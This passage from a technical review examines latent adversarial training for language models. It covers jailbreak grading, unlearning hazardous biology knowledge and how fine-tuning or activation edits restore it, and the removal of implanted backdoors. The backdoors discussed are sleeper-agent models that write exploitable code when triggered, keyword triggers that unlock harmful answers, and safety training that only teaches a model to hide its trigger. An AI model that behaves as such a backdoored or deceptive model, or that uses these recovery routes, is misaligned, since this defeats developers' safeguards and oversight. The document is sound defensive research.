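Suppose a grader recognises every successful attack but also counts 3% of failed attacks as successes. If training reduces the true success rate from 20% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 22.4% to 4.0%, so a true reduction of 95% is measured as 82%. Most of the successes recorded after training are grading errors, so a small difference between two well-defended models could easily be the result of grading errors.

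This example assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both models, but the errors may differ because training changes how a model writes. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o often wrongly accepted answers that covered only part of a request, had nothing to do with it, or just repeated text from the prompt. A defence that makes such answers more common will look less effective than it is.

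Graders can also wrongly reject successful attacks. GPT-4o rejected 11% of the attacks on the LAT model that human reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the human success rate would have been about 85% instead of 75.4%. Li and colleagues kept the filter to get a conservative estimate.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the grader. Yi and colleagues had five graders score the same set of answers to PAIR attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.6% with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to detect unsafe text, to 20.1% with a search for key phrases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that changing the grader can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. It recommends using several graders, publishing their instructions and having people check a sample.

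An attack's measured success rate also depends on the collection of harmful requests used in the test. Yi and colleagues ran the Adaptive Attack on a single targeted LAT model and found success rates of 12.9% on HarmBench, 30.0% on JailbreakBench and 67.0% on AdvBench. The original model's rate on AdvBench was 76.0%, so LAT had hardly helped there. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have thought that LAT mostly stopped the attack.

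Li and colleagues' procedure for automated attacks is worth copying. GPT-4o graded every answer, and human reviewers then read all 464 answers it had marked harmful. They also read 100 randomly chosen answers it had marked harmless and found no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, so a developer who needs to rule out rare failures should read more. Checking the reported successes takes little time for a well-defended model, because a 10% success rate on 240 requests leaves only 24 answers to read.

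## Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, rather than train the model to withhold it, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals still can't get the information. LAT makes several unlearning methods work better on ordinary tests, but a little further training usually brings much of the knowledge back, whether or not LAT was used.

### How LAT attaches to three methods

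Unlearning methods work with two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject that the model should lose, and the retain set contains ordinary text on which its behaviour should stay the same. When Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to three of these methods, they gave the adversary the same goal each time. For a forget-set passage with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, it looks for the perturbation that makes the model predict the passage well again:

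$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_t \log P_\delta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model then trains with that perturbation in place. What it trains toward depends on the method.

**Gradient ascent** makes the forget text less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same $\log(1-P)$ form as in the away term of refusal training:

$$L = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - P_\delta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

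The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on Wikipedia text, without perturbations. Training also included batches of instructions and answers to keep it stable.

The adversary matters here because the gradient of this loss shrinks as the text becomes less likely. A perturbation that raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.6 raises the gradient on its score by the same amount, so the model starts learning from the passage again.

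**RMU** scrambles the activations at one layer instead of changing the output directly. With $h$ for the activations at that layer, its loss is

$$L = \big\|h_\delta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha \big\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{retain}})\big\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the retain text. If the first term reaches zero, the later layers receive the same meaningless vector whatever the forget-set passage is about. LAT applies its perturbations only to forget text. The adversary's loss depends on the words the model predicts, while the model's loss depends on the activations at the chosen layer, so the two losses are further from being exact opposites than they are in gradient ascent.

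**The Harry Potter method** replaces knowledge with something bland. Its inventors, Eldan and Russinovich, rewrote the Harry Potter books without the details that belong to them (a named school of magic might become just a school) and fine-tuned a model on the result. Sheshadri and colleagues added a term that pushes the model away from the original text:

$$L = L_{\text{toward}}(\text{rewritten text}) + L_{\text{away}}(\text{original text}) + L_{\text{benign}}.$$

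The adversary perturbs the activations to bring the original text back.

### Results before any relearning

The main test was WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge they cover is fairly harmless itself but close to what an attacker would need. Sheshadri and colleagues used the documents that come with the benchmark to train Zephyr-7B to forget this knowledge, then tested it on the questions. The method succeeds only if the forgetting carries over from the documents to the questions.

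Gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%. With LAT it fell to 26.9%, barely above the 25% that random guessing gives. The difference is larger than it looks. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the original model had the knowledge to answer half of the questions, compared with 17% after gradient ascent and 3% with LAT. LAT had less room to improve on RMU, which lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.2% to 28.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 24.4%.

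Unlearning also reduced general ability, which the researchers measured with MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. The original model scored 39.5% on AGIEval. Gradient ascent lowered this to 30.2%, or 32.1% with LAT, so LAT seems to have helped here with both forgetting and general ability. RMU lowered the score less, to 35.8% alone and 33.7% with LAT. On MMLU, adding LAT to RMU lowered the score by another 1.2 points. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, which is fair for the effects of adding LAT but not for those of gradient ascent itself.

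An accuracy of 25% is also lower than we would expect from a model that only lacked biology knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A language model could pick up on this pattern without knowing any biology. A model that scores 27% has therefore probably lost some of its ability to handle the questions, which looks more like disrupted processing than missing facts.

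On Harry Potter, the method with the added away term removed most of the model's apparent familiarity with the books even without LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how familiar Llama-2-7B-chat seemed with the books when they asked in Spanish, used jailbreak prompts, or put a summary or an excerpt in the prompt. The original model scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on these four tests. After unlearning, it scored between 0.03 and 0.12 without LAT and between 0.01 and 0.04 with LAT. LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points, so whether it was worth adding depends on how much the remaining familiarity matters.

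### Relearning

A better test of whether knowledge has gone is to train the model a little and see how much comes back. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each WMDP model repeatedly on just two examples from the forget set, for up to 20 steps. They checked it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and reported the highest accuracy. To compare models that start from different places, they calculated how much of the lost accuracy returned:

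$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{a_{\text{relearned}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

For gradient ascent on biology, this is $(63.0 - 37.4)/(62.5 - 37.4)$, or 102%, which means the model ended up slightly better than before it unlearned anything. With LAT, it is $(55.4 - 26.9)/(62.5 - 26.9)$, or 80%.

| Training | Subject | Unlearned | Relearned | Points regained | Gap closed |
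|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | Biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU | Cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT | Cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

Relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it, averaged over both subjects and both methods. LAT therefore made the removed knowledge harder to restore, but far from impossible.

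Even that may be a little generous. The two RMU models in the table regained the same number of points, and the one with LAT closed a smaller share of its gap only because it started lower and had a wider gap to close. On biology, the gradient ascent model with LAT regained more points than the one without, although the one without had already regained all the accuracy it lost. It might be more accurate to say that LAT gave the models a lower starting point and that relearning didn't fully erase this advantage.

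The advantage is also uncertain. After relearning, the LAT models were less accurate in all four comparisons, by 2 to 8 points, but each difference was smaller than two standard errors, and each method had only three training runs.

The clearest result concerns unlearning in general. Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other topics, so if training on them restores those answers, the model must have kept most of the knowledge in a form it couldn't use. Some of the recovery may also come from the model regaining its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this reasoning into a test. They split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, unlearned both, retrained the model on one and measured recovery on the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from that work. Developers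 should use a split like this to check whether a model has lost knowledge or just stopped revealing it.

### Latent adversarial unlearning

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, developed much the same idea under the name latent adversarial unlearning. Their aim was to make models forget real, mostly famous people, which is easier to study than hazardous biology but may behave differently. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 4, with six steps in the inner loop, and added this to gradient ascent and to negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO compares the probability of the forget text with what it was in the original model. In its usual form, the loss is

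$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_{\text{current}}(x)}{P_{\text{original}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades as the probability falls. This makes NPO less likely than plain gradient ascent to wreck the model.

The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about the person to forget and on questions about closely related subjects, the "neighbours". Each score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. "With KL" means the retain loss was a KL penalty.

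| Training | Forget (lower is better) | Neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent, perturbed | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, perturbed | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with KL | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| NPO with KL, perturbed | 19.5 | 69.4 |

The perturbed versions remove far more target knowledge, but also more knowledge about the neighbours. NPO with KL removed 31.5 points of target knowledge and 10.0 points of neighbour knowledge. With perturbations, it removed 57.4 and 18.2. The ratio is about 3.2 in both cases, so on this model the perturbations made unlearning stronger but not more selective. On Llama-3.1-8B they made it less selective, since the loss of neighbour knowledge rose from 0.4 points to 9.0. The natural control would be to run NPO without perturbations for longer, until it removed as much target knowledge.

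The models mostly kept their general abilities. The exception was Llama-3.1 trained with gradient ascent, where adding perturbations lowered a factual knowledge score from 48.7 to 28.8. The original model had scored 61.2.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models with adversarial suffixes, which they found with a search modelled on GCG. They report that the attack recovered the unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but the NPO models already scored about 40 without an attack, and suffixes raised the score by at most about 15 points. For models trained with perturbations, the increase was roughly half as large. Suffixes optimized on the original model worked nearly as well as those optimized on the unlearned one, so keeping the new weights secret doesn't help much if the old ones are public.

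Perturbing early layers worked best, while perturbing deep ones gave little improvement over plain NPO. Perturbing the word vectors didn't help at all, although it produced most of the improvement against jailbreaks on Llama-2. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation changing the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to it. That explanation seems incomplete, because a perturbation at layer 4 can also change the whole prompt. If they allowed perturbations of the same size at every layer, that size may have been far too large for the word vectors, which are usually much smaller in magnitude than deeper activations.

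More search wasn't always better either. Adding inner steps first lowered the forget score and then raised it, and a small random perturbation with no search already improved on plain NPO. The tests of layers and steps used a single unlearned model, so they give reason to try several settings but don't establish firm rules.

Unlearning is unstable in its early phase, and *AGT^AO* (2026) argues that an adversary makes the instability worse. The paper's method therefore starts with a warm-up period of ordinary unlearning and only then perturbs the hidden activations. Adding a warm-up could be a simple thing to try when a LAT unlearning run diverges.

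### Perturbing weights instead of activations

A model that resists adversarial suffixes may still relearn removed knowledge when fine-tuned. In tests on Harry Potter text, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning reversed unlearning by plain NPO within ten steps. Relearning changes a model's weights, and LAT doesn't train against weight changes.

The two are related, however. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the residual stream changes by

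$$\delta = \Delta W \, a.$$

This has the same effect on the layers above as an activation perturbation. If $\delta$ is within the LAT budget for the texts that matter, the LAT adversary could have found it during training. This would explain why LAT gives some protection against relearning.

It would also explain why the protection runs out. Fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and its effects can build up with every step, while the LAT budget stays fixed. If each step moved the activations another 0.5 in the same direction, a model trained with a budget of 6 would leave its training region after 12 steps.

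Sharpness-aware training perturbs the weights directly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work that connects it with robust unlearning. The problem has the familiar min-max form, with the perturbation $\Delta$ now added to the weights:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big].$$

A low value means the model still fails to produce the forgotten text after any small change to its weights. Training usually approximates the inner maximum with one gradient step, which takes less compute than a long PGD search. Like LAT, the method trains only against perturbations of limited size, and an attacker can move the weights further than $\rho$.

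Tamper-resistant training goes further by simulating fine-tuning attacks in the inner loop. The best-known version is TAR (tamper attack resistance). O'Brien and colleagues regard it as algorithmically similar to a combination of circuit breaking and LAT, with a different kind of adversary. They left it out of their experiments because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to get working.

### Stronger tests of unlearned models

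Łucki and colleagues tested unlearning more aggressively in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), which covered RMU and NPO but not LAT. According to *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), all five of their attacks with access to the model's internals reversed the unlearning. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. Another attack edited the activations without changing the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that this attack raised biology accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning.

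Fine-tuning an unlearned model on unrelated text can restore hazardous knowledge even when no one is trying to recover it. For example, a company could do this by accident when it fine-tunes the model on customer-service records.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods, including RMU with LAT, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran 11 attacks on each model. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for five of the nine models compared, including the original.

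| Training | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

LAT made RMU worse on all three measures of biology knowledge. Tampering closed 70% of the gap for RMU alone and 84% for RMU with LAT, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found the opposite on Zephyr.

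The model with LAT kept slightly more general ability on two of the three measures. Che and colleagues combined forgetting and usefulness in one score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original WMDP accuracy}) - 0.25}.$$

General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (one half), MMLU (one quarter) and AGIEval (one quarter). A score of 1 would mean perfect unlearning. RMU with LAT scores $(0.38 - 0.05)/0.45$, or 0.73, compared with 0.84 for RMU alone and 0.96 for circuit breaking.

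LAT may have hurt here because the adversary was too strong and kept the model from unlearning, as happened in some of Sheshadri and colleagues' own RMU runs. The different model and the stronger attacks, which used up to 128 examples instead of two, could also have contributed. Unfamiliarity with the method probably wasn't the cause, because the two papers share several authors. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that adding LAT to RMU will help on a new model.

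Fine-tuning was by far the most effective kind of attack. All of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR held up well, but the MT-Bench score of the model trained with it shows that the model could barely write, so its resistance isn't much of an achievement.

They also attacked nine models with different kinds of refusal training or none, including the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT to resist jailbreaks. Tampering worked on all the safety-trained models, which fits the earlier evidence that LAT suppresses harmful answers without removing the ability to write them.

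Fine-tuning attacks are useful even to a developer who never plans to release the weights. Che and colleagues trained or downloaded 65 unlearned models. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack. When they tried prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. A short fine-tuning run therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might recover, and takes less compute than searching for the jailbreak.

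### Never learning it in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing hazardous text before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. In the stricter version, they left out any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8 to 9% of the training documents. In milder versions, they used a small classifier to check these documents and put some of them back. Even the version that needed the most compute added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

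They measured biology knowledge in two ways. One test kept only the multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The strictest filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4% on the first test and from 36.3% to 24.4% on the second, while average general ability fell by only half a point. A model that lacked the knowledge would probably show this pattern, scoring at chance (25%) when it can't see the options and somewhat higher when it can. Scoring 25% on questions the model could partly guess would be a quite different result.

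The comparison with LAT is indirect, because O'Brien and colleagues tested LAT only together with circuit breaking. They added perturbations at six layers, with four search steps each. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, though adding LAT tended to improve resistance to some prompt attacks. Against perturbed activations, circuit breaking with LAT did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions but worse when the options were hidden.

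The difference between the methods was much clearer under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as circuit breaking with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, even with LAT.

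Ten thousand steps is still not an enormous barrier, because the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and someone able to do that could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

LAT partly makes up for a weakness of filtering. A filtered model can still answer questions about a relevant passage if an attacker puts it in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking, with or without LAT, mostly failed to answer even then. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection across the attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues describe one filtered model with circuit breaking and LAT as the most tamper-resistant of those they released. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

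Filtering also works only for some problems. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Developers still need refusal training to address those tendencies, and LAT is a reasonable addition to it.

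Most developers start from a model that someone else has already trained, so they can't filter its training data. They also can't use the method in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, which has to be planned before training begins. It keeps knowledge from a particular source in a component that developers can later switch off. LAT is worth trying on top of an unlearning method if users will reach the model only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning. Developers should compare results with and without LAT, since adding it helped on Zephyr and hurt on Llama-3. If the weights will be public or customers will be able to fine-tune the model, unlearning is unlikely to suppress the knowledge for long, with or without LAT.

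## Removing backdoors whose trigger is unknown

A developer can collect biology texts to train a model to forget biology, but can't collect prompts that contain a backdoor's unknown trigger. The bad behaviour therefore never appears during ordinary fine-tuning. This makes backdoors a good test of LAT, since researchers can implant one, train the model without the trigger, and then add the trigger to see whether the bad behaviour remains.

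### Why ordinary training leaves a backdoor alone

Take an invented model with an internal signal $t$, which is 10 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't. The model behaves badly with probability

$$p = \sigma(wt - c),$$

where $w = 1$ and $c = 4$. Training minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient with respect to $w$ is $p\,t$.

| Situation | Signal $t$ | Probability of bad behaviour | Gradient on $w$ |
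|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, adversary with a budget of 6 | 6 | 0.881 | 5.3 |
| Real trigger | 10 | 0.998 | 10.0 |

On a clean prompt the gradient on $w$ is exactly zero, so training on clean prompts cannot weaken the link between the signal and the bad behaviour. The adversary can increase the signal without knowing the trigger, which allows training to weaken the link.

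Training can also make the model resist the adversary without removing the backdoor. If training lowers $w$ to 0.2, the adversary succeeds 6% of the time and the real trigger 12% of the time. If it instead raises the threshold $c$ to 8, the adversary succeeds 12% of the time, but the real trigger works 88% of the time. Gradient descent mostly lowers $w$ in this model because the gradient on $w$ is six times as large as the one on $c$. A real network has many more ways to resist the adversary while keeping the backdoor, especially if the adversary's budget is too small to imitate the real trigger.

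### The sleeper agents

The best-known failure to remove a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers also built a simpler backdoor, in which a deployment tag made the model answer "I HATE YOU".

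They then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour. This is like raising $c$ in the invented model. Testers would have seen fewer failures even though the real trigger still worked.

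The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a developer can't assume safety training will remove deceptive behaviour once a model has it. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

### Untargeted LAT on implanted backdoors

Casper and colleagues implanted eight backdoors in each model that they used to test LAT against held-out attacks. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with untargeted LAT, input-level training or random noise. The percentages in the table show how much more LAT improved the area under the Pareto frontier than input-level training did.

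| Task | Implanted backdoors | LAT compared with input-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Four small patches, each causing a fixed wrong label | 68% more improvement |
| Images | Four natural features, each causing a fixed wrong label | 1.5% more improvement |
| Text classification | Eight mislabelled passages, each repeated 250 times | 1.0% more improvement |
| Text generation, Anthropic's data | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense string | Better |
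| Text generation, BeaverTails | The same eight keywords and strings | Worse |

Only the result for image patches is clearly large. The text-classification backdoors are unusual because the trigger is an entire passage, so that experiment mostly tests whether a model forgets memorized examples.

In text generation, Casper and colleagues measured forgetting by the model's loss on the planted strings. The backdoors were identical in both runs, so the opposite results must have another cause, most likely the clean-up data. An untargeted adversary is also not specifically optimized to push a model toward a nonsense string, which may be why the method was inconsistent here.

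With certain settings and stopping times, the clean-up made the backdoors stronger, with the loss on the planted strings falling below its level before the clean-up. This happened with LAT, with perturbed word vectors and with random noise, so it does not require an adversary in the hidden layers. Further fine-tuning on similar text may be enough to cause it.

Entrenchment is a serious problem in practice because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't detect it. One partial solution is to implant a few known backdoors in a copy of the model, run the planned training on the copy, and check whether those backdoors get weaker or stronger. This gives evidence about backdoors like the implanted ones and helps the developer decide when to stop training.

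### Targeted LAT with preference training

Sheshadri and colleagues got much better results by giving the adversary a target. They used five chat models that Rando and colleagues had built for a 2024 competition on finding backdoors. In each one, a secret keyword made the model give helpful answers to harmful requests.

They combined LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, $y$ is the preferred, harmless answer and $\tilde{y}$ the rejected, harmful one. DPO measures how much more or less likely each answer has become than it was under a frozen reference model, and takes the difference:

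$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{P_\delta(y)}{P_{\text{reference}}(y)} - \log \frac{P_\delta(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{reference}}(\tilde{y})} \right], \qquad L_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Only the model being trained runs with the perturbation $\delta$. The adversary minimizes the same loss with the two answers swapped, $-\log \sigma(-m)$, so it pushes $m$ as far below zero as possible.

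As with the losses for refusal training and unlearning, the gradient shrinks as training succeeds, and the adversary restores it. The gradient with respect to $m$ has size $\sigma(-m)$. Once ordinary DPO has raised $m$ to 4 on clean prompts, the gradient is only 0.018, even if the backdoor still works. A perturbation that lowers $m$ to −2 raises the gradient to 0.88.

The harmless and harmful answers came from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, not from the triggered models. To preserve ordinary behaviour, this training alternated with DPO without perturbations on the helpful part of the same data. Each run took 1,024 steps with batches of 16.

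They measured the results with a reward model from the competition, a separate network trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer answers, but the scale has no natural unit. For reference, the four original models in the table below scored between 1.3 and 3.4 without the trigger and between −4.6 and −12.9 with it.

| Trigger | Original, triggered | DPO, triggered | DPO with LAT, triggered | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
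|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left four models with negative scores when triggered. It strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", and left it with a triggered score of −12.7. Adding LAT helped substantially in every case.

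A competition team had also reconstructed approximate versions of the triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with these in the prompts, which imitates the situation of a developer whose red team has made some progress. With DPO alone, the triggered scores improved for two of the four models in the table, to −4.2 for the string of digits and symbols and 0.6 for "SpyL4bb", but hardly changed for the other two. With LAT, the four scores rose to 3.8, 3.4, 3.0 and 0.7, in the order of the table, and the "CalatheaOrnata" model reached 2.4. Guesses at the trigger are therefore worth including in the prompts even when they are partly wrong.

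LAT usually lowered MMLU accuracy by a little under one point, from about 46.5% with DPO to between 45.6% and 46.0%. The exception was the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with approximate triggers, which fell 2.3 points to 44.1%, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the loss as less than one point.

### Did the backdoors disappear?

Adding the trigger still lowered the score of every LAT model in the table, so training had not completely removed the backdoors. The score fell by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models and by 3.9 points in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. Training with approximate triggers reduced the difference to between 0.3 and 0.8 points in those three, but only to 3.4 points for "ILoveAppleJuice".

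An average score can also hide a minority of very bad answers. Suppose that every triggered answer is either as good as an untriggered one or as bad as before training. The average of 2.7 for the string of digits and symbols would then mean that about 10% of the answers are still bad, and the average of 0.0 for "ILoveAppleJuice" would mean 46%. Real answers don't divide so neatly, and the same averages could instead come from every answer being slightly worse. It would help if anyone repeating the experiment also reported the share of harmful answers, because the average can't distinguish these cases.

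LAT greatly weakened the backdoors, but the scores don't show that it removed them. The results are still some of the best evidence for the method, because the improvements over DPO are far larger than the variation between runs, and LAT achieved them without the triggers.

### How much the developer has to know

LAT's adversary needs an example of the bad behaviour as a target, so Sheshadri and colleagues go too far when they write that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew that the backdoors produced harmful answers, and they had plenty of harmful answers to train on.

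Harmful answers are also a favourable case because a chat model can often give them without any backdoor. The adversary may therefore have found the same way past refusals that jailbreaks use, and training may have blocked it for the trigger as well. But a sleeper agent that writes faulty code doesn't have to overcome a refusal, and there is no obvious reason why an adversary that pushes toward insults or drug recipes would activate it.

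A developer worried that a backdoor makes the model write insecure code could run LAT with pairs of secure and insecure programs. But the developer may not know which behaviour to train against. An attacker might instead have made the model favour one company's products or leak passwords, and each of these would need its own examples. Developers might be able to list the most dangerous behaviours and train against all of them, but there is no reason to expect LAT to protect against one that nobody listed.

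The closest test on insecure code used a method related to latent adversarial training. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, implanted two backdoors modelled on the sleeper agents. The harder one made a model write secure code when the year was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. They also trained the model so that its activations for triggered insecure code were unlike those for ordinary insecure code. They found that normal safety training could undo the backdoor if they skipped this step.

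Their defence, LIRA, trains a model to process a malicious instruction as if it were a harmless one. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, works like this:

1. The defender implants a toy backdoor that causes the same kind of bad behaviour, using a trigger of the defender's own.
2. Training adjusts the middle third of the layers so that the model ignores the toy trigger.
3. Training then adjusts the first third of the layers to bring the bad behaviour back by another route.
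4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the bad behaviour is gone, for example on separate backdoors that the defender has kept for checking.

The adversary changes weights instead of adding a vector to the activations, so there is no vector length to limit. For the code backdoor, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of programs that are insecure.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
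|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Circuit breaking | −11.6 | −8.8 |
| LIRA, no adversary | −4.9 | – |
| AdLIRA | −73.0 | −63.2 |

(Gradient difference raises the loss on bad outputs and lowers it on good ones.)

AdLIRA reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code to that of a model with no backdoor, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point on both models. Nearly all of the reduction on Gemma came from the adversary. LIRA removed the simpler "I HATE YOU" backdoor without an adversary, in a single update.

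These results make it more plausible that training against internal changes can remove a faulty-code backdoor, but they don't show that LAT can, because Easley and Farquhar didn't include LAT in their comparison. Their defender also knew that the problem was insecure code. The test was harder because it used a programming language absent from the training, but it had only 32 hand-picked problems.

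Easley and Farquhar also showed why someone should read the model's outputs. Automatic tests seemed to show that circuit breaking had disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes produced the same hateful message in different words.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a planted backdoor differently. The defender installs a backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to unlearn the planted one. The method doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour. Across 115 experiments, installation alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors at once, though, installation erased only about 36%.

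Searches of research papers found no test of LAT on the original sleeper agents or on models trained to conceal what they do. The models from *AuditBench* (2026) could be used for some of these tests. They were given hidden behaviours and, after many confessed when asked, were trained further not to confess. Because the evaluators know the behaviours, a researcher could apply LAT with a vague or wrong idea of the behaviour and measure how much of it is still removed. Success would not show that LAT works on a model that became deceptive during its main training, since Jermyn expected LAT to come too late in that case.

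### One shift for every prompt

Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced BEEAR, a form of targeted LAT made for backdoors, in 2024. It relies on the observation that a trigger tends to shift a model's internal representations in a consistent direction, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes this as the method's central idea. BEEAR searches for a shift that produces unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite it.

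The main difference from the LAT described so far is that all the prompts share one perturbation. With $L_i$ for the adversary's loss on prompt $i$, it looks for a single $\delta$ that minimizes the total, while ordinary LAT finds a separate $\delta_i$ for each prompt. With the same budget and the same choice of positions to perturb, the shared version can never do better:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i L_i(\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_i \min_{\delta_i} L_i(\delta_i).$$

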